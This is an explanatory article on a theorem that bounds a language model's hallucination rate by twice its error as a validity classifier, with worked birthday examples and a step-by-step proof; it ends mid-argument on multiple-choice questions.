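# Reducing language model generation errors to binary validity classification

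## What does it mean to reduce text generation to a yes-or-no question?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently and confidently as facts. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology, offered a mathematical account of how hallucinations arise in the first stage of training. It compares writing a text with labelling a finished text as acceptable or not. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proves that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate when its probabilities are used to label texts, minus two correction terms.

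Labelling text as valid or invalid is a yes-or-no task, and statisticians have studied the causes of errors in such tasks for decades. If the comparison between labelling and generating text holds, much of what they have learned also applies to generated text.

### Base models and cross-entropy

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To generate text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes new probabilities for the word after it. (Real models work with tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word. The difference hardly matters here, except when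 it comes to counting letters.)

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of the whole text. The theorem therefore treats the model as a single probability distribution over complete texts, and generation as one draw from it.

Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which further training (post-training) turns into an assistant. In pretraining, developers minimise the cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 for a word given probability 0.44, 2.53 for a word given 0.08, and zero for a word given probability 1. Summed over a text x, these losses equal −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the model's probability for the whole text.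 The cross-entropy is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts drawn from p, the distribution that the training texts come from. That average is lowest when p̂ equals p, so minimising it moves the model towards the distribution of its training text.

The formula does not include truth. A false sentence affects the loss only because any probability assigned to it is unavailable for the texts that do occur. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that makes up whole sentences like this one, including the person, place and day, will nearly always produce something untrue, even though it may be using the same probabilities.

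### Valid texts, errors and classifiers

Counting hallucinations requires defining an error, which is hard because a single answer may contain several vague claims, some of them half right. Kalai and colleagues assume that each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid or an error, without specifying how to classify the hard cases. Learning theorists make the same simplification when they assume that each photograph shows either a dog or a cat, without deciding how to label one that contains both.

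The split between valid texts and errors can follow any standard. If the concern is hallucination, the errors are plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood, but misspelled texts could be the errors instead. "I don't know" can count as valid because it makes no factual claim. The generative error rate is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training distribution contains no errors. Real training text contains many, but under this assumption the model's errors must have some cause other than repeating people's mistakes.

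Binary classification means sorting things into two classes. Usually, a learner receives correctly labelled examples and must then label new ones. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the example of a learner that gets the colour and softness of papayas somebody has already tasted, each marked tasty or not tasty, and must predict whether the next papaya is tasty. A classifier that labels texts "valid" or "error" can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an erroneous text labelled valid, and a false negative is a valid text labelled an error.

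Pretraining supplies no such labels. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains for general readers that the training text consists only of positive examples, and the model has to approximate their overall distribution. Learning from text alone therefore looks like a different problem from learning to classify papayas. To connect the two, Kalai and colleagues set up a labelled task, the is-it-valid problem. Half of its examples come from the training distribution and are labelled "valid". The other half are errors picked uniformly at random and labelled "error". A classifier that always answers "valid" is wrong on half the examples, so a useful one has to do better.

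### What a reduction shows

A reduction turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Anyone who can square numbers can also multiply them, since xy equals half of (x + y)² − x² − y², and addition, subtraction and halving are easy. Squaring is therefore at least as hard as multiplying, apart from those easy steps. In general, if solving A gives a solution to B, then A is at least as hard as B. Complexity theorists rely on this kind of argument, most famously to show that certain problems are NP-hard.

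In machine learning, people have mostly used reductions to build systems. The standard example in *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) is assigning an item to one of k classes by training k yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. If those classifiers have an average error rate of ε, the combined system has an error rate of at most (k − 1)ε. With ten classes and a 1% average error, that is 9%. Breaking ties at random and biasing the yes-or-no classifiers towards "yes" lowers the bound to roughly kε/2, or 5%. Such a bound limits how much accuracy can be lost in going from one problem to the other.

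The hallucination result has the same form, but Kalai and colleagues use it to prove that A is difficult, where A is generating valid text and B is the is-it-valid problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, Vempala (2025) describes how to turn a language model into a classifier. The classifier looks up the probability that the model assigns to a text and labels the text valid if that probability is above a fixed threshold. This requires no new training, and the model never has to answer a question about validity in words. Up to the corrections, a model with few generative errors gives a classifier with few misclassifications, so if the classifier makes many misclassifications, the model must make many generative errors.

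The backwards reading of the reduction matters most where nobody could classify well. The is-it-valid problem is in one respect easier than pretraining, because it provides labelled examples of errors and pretraining does not. If a learner with those examples still cannot separate valid texts from errors, a classifier made from a language model's probabilities cannot be expected to do better, and the model will generate errors.

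If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a base model that has learned the general form of birthday sentences will spread its probability more or less evenly over 365 dates. Because the distribution is nearly flat, a classifier that applies a threshold to these probabilities can't separate the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and a date sampled from the model will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

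### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

Kalai and colleagues draw three cases side by side, each as a scatter of valid and erroneous examples with a dashed line for the learned classifier. Birthdays are the hardest of the three. In the spelling case, the valid text is "Greetings. How can I help?" and the error is "Greatings. How kan eye help?" Correct spelling follows regular patterns that recur often in the training text, so the line separates the two groups cleanly. Base models seldom misspell words, as one would expect from the reduction.

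For letter counting, "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" is valid and "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" is an error. A simple rule separates valid statements from errors, but the model is badly suited to it. The model receives text as tokens, so a word like DEEPSEEK may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides most of the individual letters. The drawing illustrates this mismatch with a straight line used to separate a circular region from its surroundings. More examples would not help much, because no straight line can do this.

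Birthdays are hard to classify because the facts themselves follow no pattern. The valid examples include one invented person's date of birth and the sentence "I don't know Zdan's birthday", and the errors are wrong dates for other invented people. No line separating valid examples from errors would generalise, whatever its shape, because a name doesn't indicate a date. OpenAI makes the same point with pets. Given millions of labelled photographs, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the animals' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes however advanced it was.

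The three cases have little in common as writing failures, but each is a familiar kind of classification problem. One is easy, one needs a better model, and one lacks the necessary information.

### Why the claim needs a proof

The informal claim that a model which cannot tell valid texts from errors will produce errors is false, because a model could answer "I don't know" every time and never hallucinate. Vempala raised this objection himself in the talk, right after stating the informal claim.

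That model is a very poor classifier. All its probability is on one response, so the threshold test rejects every statement of fact, true or false. Yet its generative error rate is zero. A model that recites its training data also makes no generative errors, because it only repeats randomly chosen training texts, which are valid by assumption. As a classifier, it rejects any valid text that was not in the training set. Both models make only false negatives when used as classifiers. They put all their probability on some valid responses and too little on others, so they never give a high probability to an error.

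To set these two models aside, the theorem uses the fact that both are bad at prediction. The abstaining model gives probability zero to almost everything people write, so its cross-entropy is infinite. The reciting model has the lowest possible loss on its training texts, but its loss on fresh text from the same source becomes infinite as soon as a sentence appears that it has no copy of. Neither is what developers want when they fit a model to text. One of the theorem's two correction terms makes this precise through a weak form of calibration, which here means that the model's high-probability texts occur as often under the training distribution as under the model.

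A third error-free model is harder to dismiss because it is what pretraining aims for. If p̂ matches p exactly, the model never generates errors, because the training distribution contains none. It is also an excellent classifier, since it gives every error a probability of zero and rejects only those valid texts so rare that they fall below the threshold. The model is therefore consistent with the claim, and it shows that prediction as such does not force a model to make things up. But reaching it would take unlimited error-free data. Kalai and colleagues analyze error-free training sets that are large but finite and may contain many abstentions.

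To distinguish these cases, a proof has to quantify how much generative error follows from a given amount of misclassification, and how much of that error a model can avoid by departing from the distribution it was trained to match.

### From arbitrary facts to a general bound

The work grew out of a narrower theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, released as a preprint in 2023 and presented in 2024 at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle, such as who ate what for lunch. It assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and that the model generates text without a prompt. Under these assumptions, a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason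 for a model to err on systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, and remarked that people might not call such errors hallucinations.

The general reduction applies the same inequality to misspellings, miscounts and invented birthdays, and it allows for prompts and abstention. The four authors submitted a manuscript to *Nature* on 1 July 2025, and the preprint came out in September. The journal accepted the paper on 15 April 2026, published it online on 22 April and printed it in the issue of 28 May.

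The inequality is the same in the preprint and in the journal, but the bound without prompts, a corollary in the preprint, is Theorem 1 in *Nature*. The journal version describes the result more carefully. The preprint's abstract described hallucinations as originating "simply as errors in binary classification". Kalai and colleagues now say that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them "for calibrated LLMs", so the informal claim includes the main condition, calibration. They also refer throughout to next-word prediction as the source of the pressure toward errors.

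The larger change is in emphasis, which the new title reflects. Both versions argue that common benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The journal version moves this argument to the front, proposes "open rubrics" that print the scoring rule next to each question, and adds an experiment with four commercial models on 4,326 factual questions. The argument is about how developers test and select models, and it is logically independent of the reduction.

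## What exactly does the theorem say?

For example, a language model might have to state the birthdays of 100 people, each of whom comes up equally often. The training distribution always gives the correct date, although "I don't know" would also count as valid. The base model has learned 80 of the birthdays perfectly. For the other 20 people, it has learned only that the answer is a date, so it gives each of 365 dates the same probability (ignoring leap years). It will therefore be wrong about a fifth of the time. The theorem gives nearly the same figure through classification, and the example is small enough to work out every term by hand.

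### The is-it-valid problem

The theorem has one form for models that produce texts unprompted and another for models that respond to prompts. In the unprompted form, each text is a complete statement such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". The finite set X of all plausible texts is divided into a nonempty set V of valid texts and a nonempty set E of errors. The training distribution p and the model p̂ are both probability distributions over X. The generative error rate, written err, is p̂(E), the total probability that the model assigns to errors.

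For the 100 people, X contains 365 dated statements and one abstention per person, or 36,600 texts in total. For each person, the statement with the correct date and the abstention are valid, so V contains 200 texts and E contains the other 36,400.

The target label f(x) is "+" if x is in V and "−" if x is in E. The even mixture of training texts and random errors that a classifier has to label is a distribution D:

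D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is valid

D(x) = 1/(2|E|) if x is an error

Here |E| is the number of errors. In the birthday example, p gives each true statement probability 1/100, so D gives it 1/200, while D gives each false statement 1/72,800. Abstentions get probability 0 because the training distribution contains none.

The even split matters because errors far outnumber valid texts. If the examples were drawn uniformly from all 36,600 texts, a classifier that rejected everything would be right more than 99% of the time, but under D it is wrong half the time. The errors in D are also chosen uniformly at random, so mistakes that a person or a model would be likely to make appear no more often than any others.

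### The threshold classifier

The classifier made from the model follows a single rule:

f̂(x) = "+" if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, and "−" otherwise

The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, the chance of getting any particular error when picking one uniformly at random. For a base model, p̂(x) is easy to compute, but according to the OpenAI preprint, the bound would still be meaningful if it were not.

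With 36,400 errors, the cut-off is 1/36,400. The classifier accepts only the 80 true statements about the familiar people, each of which has a model probability of 1/100. For the other 20 people, every dated statement has a probability of 1/100 × 1/365, or 1/36,500, which is just below the cut-off. The classifier therefore rejects all 7,300 dated statements about them, including the 20 true ones. It also rejects the abstentions and every false statement about the familiar people, because these have a model probability of zero.

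The gap between 1/36,500 and 1/36,400 is small but guaranteed. A given probability always comes to slightly less per date when spread evenly over all 365 dates than when spread evenly over only the 364 wrong ones.

The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that f̂(x) differs from f(x) when x comes from D. The classifier makes 20 false negatives, each with a weight of 1/200, and no false positives. So err_iiv is 20/200, or 0.10.

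### The bound without prompts

For any training distribution with p(E) = 0 and any base model p̂, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| and A is the set of texts that the classifier accepts. The birthday model gives these values:

- Twice the misclassification rate is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20.
- The valid-to-error ratio is 200/36,400, which equals 2/364, or about 0.0055.
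- A consists of the 80 true statements about familiar people. The model gives them a total probability of 80/100, and so does the training distribution, so δ = 0.
- The lower bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0 = 0.1945.
- The model's actual error rate is 20/100 × 364/365 = 0.1995, since a random date for an unfamiliar person is wrong 364 times in 365.

The misclassification rate is half the probability that the training distribution puts on rejected texts (the false negatives) plus half the share of all errors that the classifier accepts (the false positives). In the birthday example, accepting one false statement adds only 1/72,800 to the rate, whereas rejecting one true birthday adds 1/200. A model's classifier can therefore accept a few dozen errors and still be good by this measure. The rate is large when the model gives many valid texts no more probability than 1 divided by the number of errors.

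The theorem subtracts the valid-to-error ratio because the classifier can reject valid texts that are rare. Suppose "I don't know" made up one in every 500 statements about each person in the training distribution, and the model matched that distribution exactly. Each abstention would have a probability of 1/50,000, below the cut-off, so the classifier would reject all 100 of them and err_iiv would be 0.001. Doubling that gives 0.002, but the model never generates an error. Subtracting the ratio, 0.0055, keeps the inequality true.

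The subtracted term, |V|/|E|, is always enough to cover the probability that the model gives to rejected valid texts, because there are at most |V| of these texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Usually it is more than enough. The original birthday model puts only 20/36,500, about 0.0005, on the true statements that its classifier rejects, while the bound subtracts 0.0055. This difference is the whole gap between 0.1945 and 0.1995.

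The ratio is small when there are many more wrong responses than right ones. Counting abstention as valid doubles it here, from 1/364 to 2/364, which hardly matters. Ten different wordings of "I don't know" for each person would make it 11/364, or about 0.03. If every response is valid, a model can't hallucinate, as Vempala pointed out in his talk. The bound is already useless for a yes-or-no question with a single wrong answer, because the ratio is at least 1.

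The calibration gap, δ, depends on the model as well as the task. It is large when the model gives the accepted texts much more or much less total probability than the training distribution does. Fitting a model by minimizing cross-entropy tends to make δ small.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks the inequality on three models that never make an error: a perfect copy of the training distribution, a model that always abstains, and one that picks valid texts at random. The table applies the same check to the 100 birthdays and adds two models that do make errors. The valid-to-error ratio is 0.0055 in every row.

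| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all 100 birthdays | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Knows 80, guesses evenly for 20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| Knows none, guesses evenly for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.50 | 1 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among the 200 valid texts | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |

A negative bound is uninformative, since no error rate is below zero. The model with no knowledge of the birthdays and the model that always abstains have the same misclassification rate, because both classifiers reject all 100 true birthdays, so only δ makes their bounds differ. The last row shows that δ = 0 is a weak requirement. That model abstains half the time, while the training distribution contains no abstentions, but the texts its classifier accepts are all valid and have a total probability of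 1 under both distributions.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the corrections. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* reported that the error rate for generating sentences is at least twice the rate the same AI would have on a simple yes-or-no question. The model that always abstains is a counterexample, because its misclassification rate is 0.50 but it generates no errors. A chatbot's score when asked "Is this true?" could also differ greatly from err_iiv, which depends only on the probabilities the model gives to finished texts.

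The inequality relates a model's generation error rate to the same model's error rate as a validity classifier, but it does not by itself show that either rate is high. To conclude that every well-calibrated base model must make a given kind of error, one also has to show that every classifier would do badly on the corresponding is-it-valid problem. This is easy to show for birthdays that never appear in the training text.

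### What the theorem assumes

The condition p(E) = 0 means that the training distribution contains no errors. It is also part of the definition of the is-it-valid problem, since the valid half of D adds up to one half only if all of p's probability lies on valid texts. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Kalai said in the lecture that he assumed clean data not only for convenience but also because errors copied from the data are more predictable and so less interesting. Kalai and his co-authors expect real, flawed data to produce higher error rates, which is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

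The set of texts has to be finite because D picks errors uniformly, and there is no uniform way to pick from an infinite list. This restriction matters little in practice, since a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts.

Restricting the set to plausible texts seems a stronger assumption, as most strings of characters are gibberish. The OpenAI preprint shows how to drop it by adding a third group of nonsensical texts, counting any nonsense the model generates towards its error rate, and giving nonsense no weight in D. The inequality and its proof still hold. This definition also keeps nonsense out of the ratio, where it could have enlarged |E| enough to make the ratio look negligible.

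The theorem also requires each text to have a fixed label, valid or invalid. A biography with one wrong date and a biography invented from start to finish each count as a single error, so the theorem bounds how often a model errs but not how badly. Some responses have no fixed label because their validity depends on what the user meant. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong for that person, but nothing in the question or the answer shows it. The preprint excludes such cases from its framework.

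The theorem places no conditions on the model itself. It can be a Transformer (the kind of neural network behind current chatbots), a table of stored sentences or an untrained program that gives every text the same probability. Neither the size of the training set nor the training method appears in the inequality. The theorem also holds for a model after post-training, although δ may then be too large for the bound to be useful.

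The theorem also doesn't assume next-word prediction, because its proof uses only the probabilities of whole texts. Any distribution over texts can be used to predict the next word by calculating how likely each continuation is after a given opening. The preprint compares this to human speakers, who also produce one word at a time. The same inequality would apply to a system that produced whole paragraphs at once, although Live Science attributes the errors to predicting one word at a time.

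### The bound with prompts

The more general form of the theorem covers models that respond to prompts, such as chatbots. Each example is a pair (c, r), where c is a prompt drawn from a distribution μ and r is a response. Each prompt c has a set V_c of valid responses and a set E_c of errors. The training distribution assigns response r the probability p(r | c), and the model assigns it p̂(r | c). The generative error rate is now the model's probability of an erroneous response, averaged over prompts drawn from μ.

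The is-it-valid problem changes accordingly. Half of its examples are prompts with responses from the training distribution. For the other half, D draws a prompt from μ and then picks one of that prompt's errors uniformly. The threshold classifier accepts r as a response to c if

p̂(r | c) > 1/min |E_c|

where min |E_c| is the smallest number of errors that any prompt has. The bound becomes

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

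where max |V_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and δ again compares the probability of the accepted pairs under the model and under the training distribution. If the only prompt is an empty one, this reduces to the earlier bound.

The cut-off now applies to the probability of a response given its prompt, because the probability of the prompt-response pair also depends on how often people ask the question. Suppose one of the 100 people came up only once in 100,000 prompts. Even if the model were certain of that person's birthday, the pair would have a probability of 1/100,000, which is below the earlier cut-off of 1/36,400. Given the prompt, the right date has a probability of 1, which is above the new cut-off.

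The smallest error set determines the cut-off because the proof requires every accepted error to be at least twice as probable under the model as under D. For a birthday question, D gives each wrong date a probability of 1/728 given the prompt, so a cut-off of 1/364 is enough. A question about someone's birth month has only 11 wrong answers, each with a probability of 1/22, so it requires a cut-off of 1/11. A single cut-off for both questions must therefore be 1/11.

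This makes the bound sensitive to unusual prompts. Adding one birth-month question to the 100 birthday questions would raise the ratio from 2/364 to 2/11, even if hardly anyone asked it. Giving each prompt its own cut-off of 1/|E_c| would avoid the problem. The proof still works, with the average of |V_c|/|E_c| over prompts as the first correction, but δ then compares the two distributions at many probability levels instead of one.

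For the original 100 questions, the two forms of the theorem give the same bound, because all the questions are equally common and each has two valid responses and 364 errors. The model gives each date for an unfamiliar person a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the right answer to 20 of the 100 questions. As before, err_iiv is 0.10, the ratio is 2/364 and δ is zero, so the bound is 0.1945.

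The birthday model belongs to a family that Kalai and colleagues define in the supplementary information to the *Nature* paper. These models memorise every answer in the training data and, for prompts the data never answer, spread their probability evenly over a set R_c of candidate answers. They also abstain exactly as often as the training distribution does. If α_c is the probability that the training distribution answers prompt c, the error rate is the sum, over the unanswered prompts, of

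μ(c) · α_c · (|R_c| − 1)/|R_c|

With α_c = 1 and 365 candidate dates, each of the 20 unfamiliar people contributes 1/100 × 364/365, which gives the 0.1995 found above.

The formula also applies when the training data contain abstentions. Suppose half the training answers for every person are "I don't know", so that α_c = 1/2. The misclassification rate falls to 0.05, the bound to 0.0945 and the actual error rate to 0.0997. But the model then abstains on half the questions about the 80 people whose birthdays it has learned, and it still gives a random date for half the questions about the other 20.

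## Why does the bound hold, and where does the factor of two come from?

For the model that has learned 80 of 100 birthdays, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1945 on the error rate, which is actually 0.1995. The proof is short and uses nothing more advanced than adding probabilities. Kalai and colleagues give it in an appendix to the OpenAI preprint and again in the methods section of the *Nature* paper.

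Every text is either valid or an error, and the threshold classifier either accepts or rejects it, so there are four groups. A is again the set of accepted texts. B is the set of rejected texts, to each of which the model assigns a probability of at most 1/|E|.

| | Valid text | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (A) | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
| Rejected (B) | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |

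The model makes a generative error whenever it produces a text from the right-hand column. The classifier's mistakes are the accepted errors and the rejected valid texts. In symbols, where A ∩ E means the texts that are in both A and E,

err = p̂(A ∩ E) + p̂(B ∩ E)

err_iiv = D(A ∩ E) + D(B ∩ V)

Accepted errors appear in both lines, so comparing them is easy. It is harder to connect the valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects with the errors that it rightly rejects, because these two groups have no texts in common.

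### Errors above the threshold

An accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E| but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test distribution D. It therefore adds more than twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate. Summing over all accepted errors gives

p̂(A ∩ E) ≥ 2 · D(A ∩ E)

The two sides are equal only if the classifier accepts no errors; otherwise the left side can be far larger. If the model always gave the same wrong date for one of the 100 people, that false statement would add 1/100 to the generative error rate and only 1/72,800 to the misclassification rate, a ratio of 728 to 1.

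### Valid texts below the threshold

D gives each valid text half its training probability, so doubling D(B ∩ V) gives p(B ∩ V). The training distribution gives errors zero probability, so p(B ∩ V) equals p(B), the probability that the classifier rejects a text drawn from the training distribution. In the birthday example, p(B) is 0.20.

If δ is zero, the model also puts 0.20 of its probability on rejected texts. The valid texts among them can hold at most 0.0055 in total, the valid-to-error ratio, so at least 0.1945 must be on errors.

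The general argument is the same. The model's probability on rejected errors is whatever it puts on B minus the part that falls on valid texts, and that part is at most |V|/|E|:

p̂(B ∩ E) = p̂(B) − p̂(B ∩ V) ≥ p̂(B) − |V|/|E|

If the model is not calibrated at the threshold, p̂(B) may be smaller than p(B), but by no more than δ. (Whatever the model adds above the threshold it must take away below, so A and B give the same δ.) Replacing p̂(B) by p(B) − δ, and p(B) by 2 · D(B ∩ V), gives

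p̂(B ∩ E) ≥ 2 · D(B ∩ V) − |V|/|E| − δ

Adding this to the inequality for accepted errors produces the theorem.

The model assigns too little probability to some valid texts that people write. Each text below the threshold can receive only a small amount of probability, and there are too few valid texts there to account for what is missing. Only the errors are numerous enough to receive it in such small amounts. The argument holds regardless of which errors receive the probability or how evenly the model spreads it.

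The argument is the same with prompts, except that responses are counted separately for each prompt and weighted by its probability μ(c). Let K be the smallest number of errors that any prompt has, and k the largest number of valid responses. An accepted error in response to prompt c then adds at most μ(c)/(2K) to the classifier's error rate and more than μ(c)/K to the generative error rate. Each prompt has at most k valid responses below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/K. Their total probability given the prompt is therefore at most k/K, and so is the average over prompts.

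### The balanced test set

The 2 in the theorem undoes a division by two in the definition of the is-it-valid problem. Let FNR be the false-negative rate, the share of valid test examples that the classifier rejects, and let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of errors that it accepts. Each kind of example makes up half the test set, so

err_iiv = ½ · FNR + ½ · FPR

Twice the misclassification rate is just the sum of the two rates, and the theorem becomes

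err ≥ FNR + FPR − |V|/|E| − δ

with no 2 in it. For the birthday model, FNR is 0.20 and FPR is zero.

If a classifier ignores its input, its false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) add up to 1. They are 0 and 1 if it accepts everything, 1 and 0 if it rejects everything, and 0.7 and 0.3 if it accepts 30% of texts at random. Its misclassification rate is half their sum, which is always 1/2, so the theorem implies a generative error rate near 1 as long as the corrections are small.

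In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues show that when all candidate answers are equally likely to be correct, the expected misclassification rate is the same whichever ones the classifier accepts. Suppose a birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates. Accepting a date is a mistake with probability 364/365, and the mistake adds 1/(2 × 364) to the misclassification rate, so the expected contribution is 1/730. Rejecting a date is a mistake with probability only 1/365, but the mistake adds 1/2, so the expected contribution is again 1/730. Summed over all 365 dates, the expected misclassification rate is 1/2.

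A misclassification rate of 1/2 and a generative error rate near 1 reflect the same lack of knowledge. Someone who has not studied for an exam will get about half of the true-or-false questions wrong and nearly all of the questions that ask for a date. This twofold difference in error rates does not mean that writing a date is twice as difficult as judging one.

The factor depends on the mix of valid examples and errors in the test set. If 90% of the examples were valid and 10% were errors, the misclassification rate would be 0.9 · FNR + 0.1 · FPR, and the same proof would guarantee a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for the same model and texts. An even split gives the largest possible factor, which is two.

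The proof uses only the probabilities of whole texts. A popular article by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, which ScienceAlert republished from The Conversation, instead attributes the doubling to mistakes that "can accumulate over multiple predictions" as a model produces a sentence word by word. Any such build-up over a long answer would be a separate effect, which the theorem does not measure.

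The theorem also limits the classifier's error rate. Since no generative error rate exceeds 1, the OpenAI preprint notes that err_iiv can be at most about 1/2 when the corrections are small. A classifier built from a language model cannot label every example wrongly, as an arbitrary classifier could. It would have to accept every error, so the model would have to give each of the |E| errors a probability above 1/|E|, and these would add up to more than 1.

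Separating the two rates also explains the choice of cut-off. With some other cut-off t in place of 1/|E|, the same steps give

err ≥ t|E| · FPR + FNR − t|V| − δ

where the two rates and δ are now those for the threshold t. Lowering t reduces the correction for rejected valid texts, but it also gives accepted errors less weight. The cut-off 1/|E| is the lowest at which accepted errors still count in full.

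The proof tolerates some errors in the training text. It uses the assumption of error-free text only when it replaces p(B ∩ V) with p(B). If a share η of the training distribution were errors, while the valid half of the test set still contained only valid texts, the same argument would give (1 − η) · FNR + FPR instead of FNR + FPR. With 5% errors, the bound would fall by at most 0.05.

### How close the bound comes

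Take one person whose birthday the model has not learned, and leave "I don't know" out of the valid responses. There is one valid answer and 364 errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. FNR is 1, FPR is 0, and δ is 0 because the classifier accepts nothing. The bound is

1 − 1/364 = 363/364

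and the true error rate is 364/365. The two differ by 1/132,860. The whole difference arises because the proof allows the rejected right answer a probability of up to 1/364, while the model gives it 1/365.

If a slightly better-informed model has ruled out one wrong date and spreads its probability evenly over the remaining 364, each has a probability of 1/364. That does not exceed the cut-off, so the classifier still rejects everything and the bound is still 363/364. The model's error rate is now 363/364 too, so the inequality cannot be improved without adding another condition.

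No larger number could replace the 2. The OpenAI preprint calls the constant "relatively tight" because err_iiv can be close to 1/2, while err can never exceed 1. With 2.1 instead of 2, the lower bound on err for the unknown birthday would be about 1.047, which is impossible.

For models in general, the proof leaves slack in identifiable places. Keeping every quantity exact, instead of replacing some of them by limits, turns the inequality into an equation:

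err = 2 · err_iiv + s − p̂(B ∩ V) − (p̂(A) − p(A))

Here s is the probability on accepted errors beyond the 1/|E| that the proof counts for each one. The theorem drops s, which is never negative, and replaces p̂(B ∩ V) with its largest possible value. For the 100 birthdays, s is zero, so the whole gap between the bound and the actual error rate comes from replacing p̂(B ∩ V).

### Which direction of miscalibration matters

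The last term of that equation can be positive or negative. The published theorem subtracts δ, the absolute difference between p̂(A) and p(A), but the proof only needs to subtract p̂(A) − p(A). This weakens the bound when the model puts more probability above the threshold than the training distribution does. When the model puts less there, the difference is negative, and subtracting it raises the bound. The bound rises because the missing probability is now below the threshold, where valid texts can have very little of it, so it must be on errors.

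Three variations on the birthday model show how much this matters. All three still give the right date the highest probability for the 80 familiar people.

- The hesitant model gives the right date a probability of only 0.5 for each familiar person and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the 364 wrong dates. For the 20 unfamiliar people it guesses evenly.
- The abstaining model is certain of the 80 birthdays and says "I don't know" for the other 20 people.
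- The bluffing model is also certain of the 80 birthdays, but for each of the other 20 people it is equally certain of one wrong date.

| Model | p̂(A) − p(A) | Published bound | Bound with signed difference | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | −0.40 | −0.205 | 0.595 | 0.599 |
| Abstaining | 0.20 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Bluffing | 0.20 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.200 |

For the hesitant model, the published lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it excludes nothing. The signed version is within half a percentage point of the true error rate. The classifiers built from the hesitant model and the original birthday model make the same decisions, so both have a misclassification rate of 0.10, but the hesitant model is three times as likely to generate an error.

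The abstaining and bluffing models have both moved 0.20 of their probability to texts that are above the threshold but never occur in the training distribution. The abstaining model has moved it to valid texts, and the bluffing model to errors. This difference barely changes the misclassification rate, since accepting 20 errors out of 36,400 adds less than 0.0003 to it. The lower bound has to hold for every model, including those that move the probability to valid texts, so it is nearly the same for both.

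A model that always outputs "I don't know" is the extreme version of the favourable case. Horokh and Rizzo note that δ for this model depends on how often the training data contain abstentions. If abstentions make up 10% of the training distribution, the model puts probability 1 on the accepted texts and the training distribution puts 0.1 there, so δ is 0.9. The classifier rejects the other 90% of valid examples, so FNR is also 0.9. The two terms cancel exactly, which leaves zero minus the ratio.

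In his talk, Vempala stressed that the theorem needs calibration only for the texts above one threshold. The signed version requires only that the model's total probability for those texts not be too high. The advantage of using an absolute value is that it connects δ directly to the training loss, which is the reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining.

### Multiple-choice questions

The bound with prompts is useless for a yes-or-no question because the ratio is at least 1. For questions with exactly one valid response, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound without either correction term.

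Let C be the smallest number of choices that any question has, counting the right answer. "I don't know" is not among the valid responses. For any model, there is some threshold t between 0 and 1 for which

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · err_iiv(t)

where err_iiv(t) is the misclassification rate of the classifier that accepts a response when its probability exceeds t.

The proof in the supplement picks t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A response with a probability of 0.4 exceeds the threshold whenever t is below 0.4, which happens 40% of the time. A random threshold therefore accepts each response exactly as often as the model would generate it. This allows the proof to calculate both kinds of classification mistake from the generative error rate:

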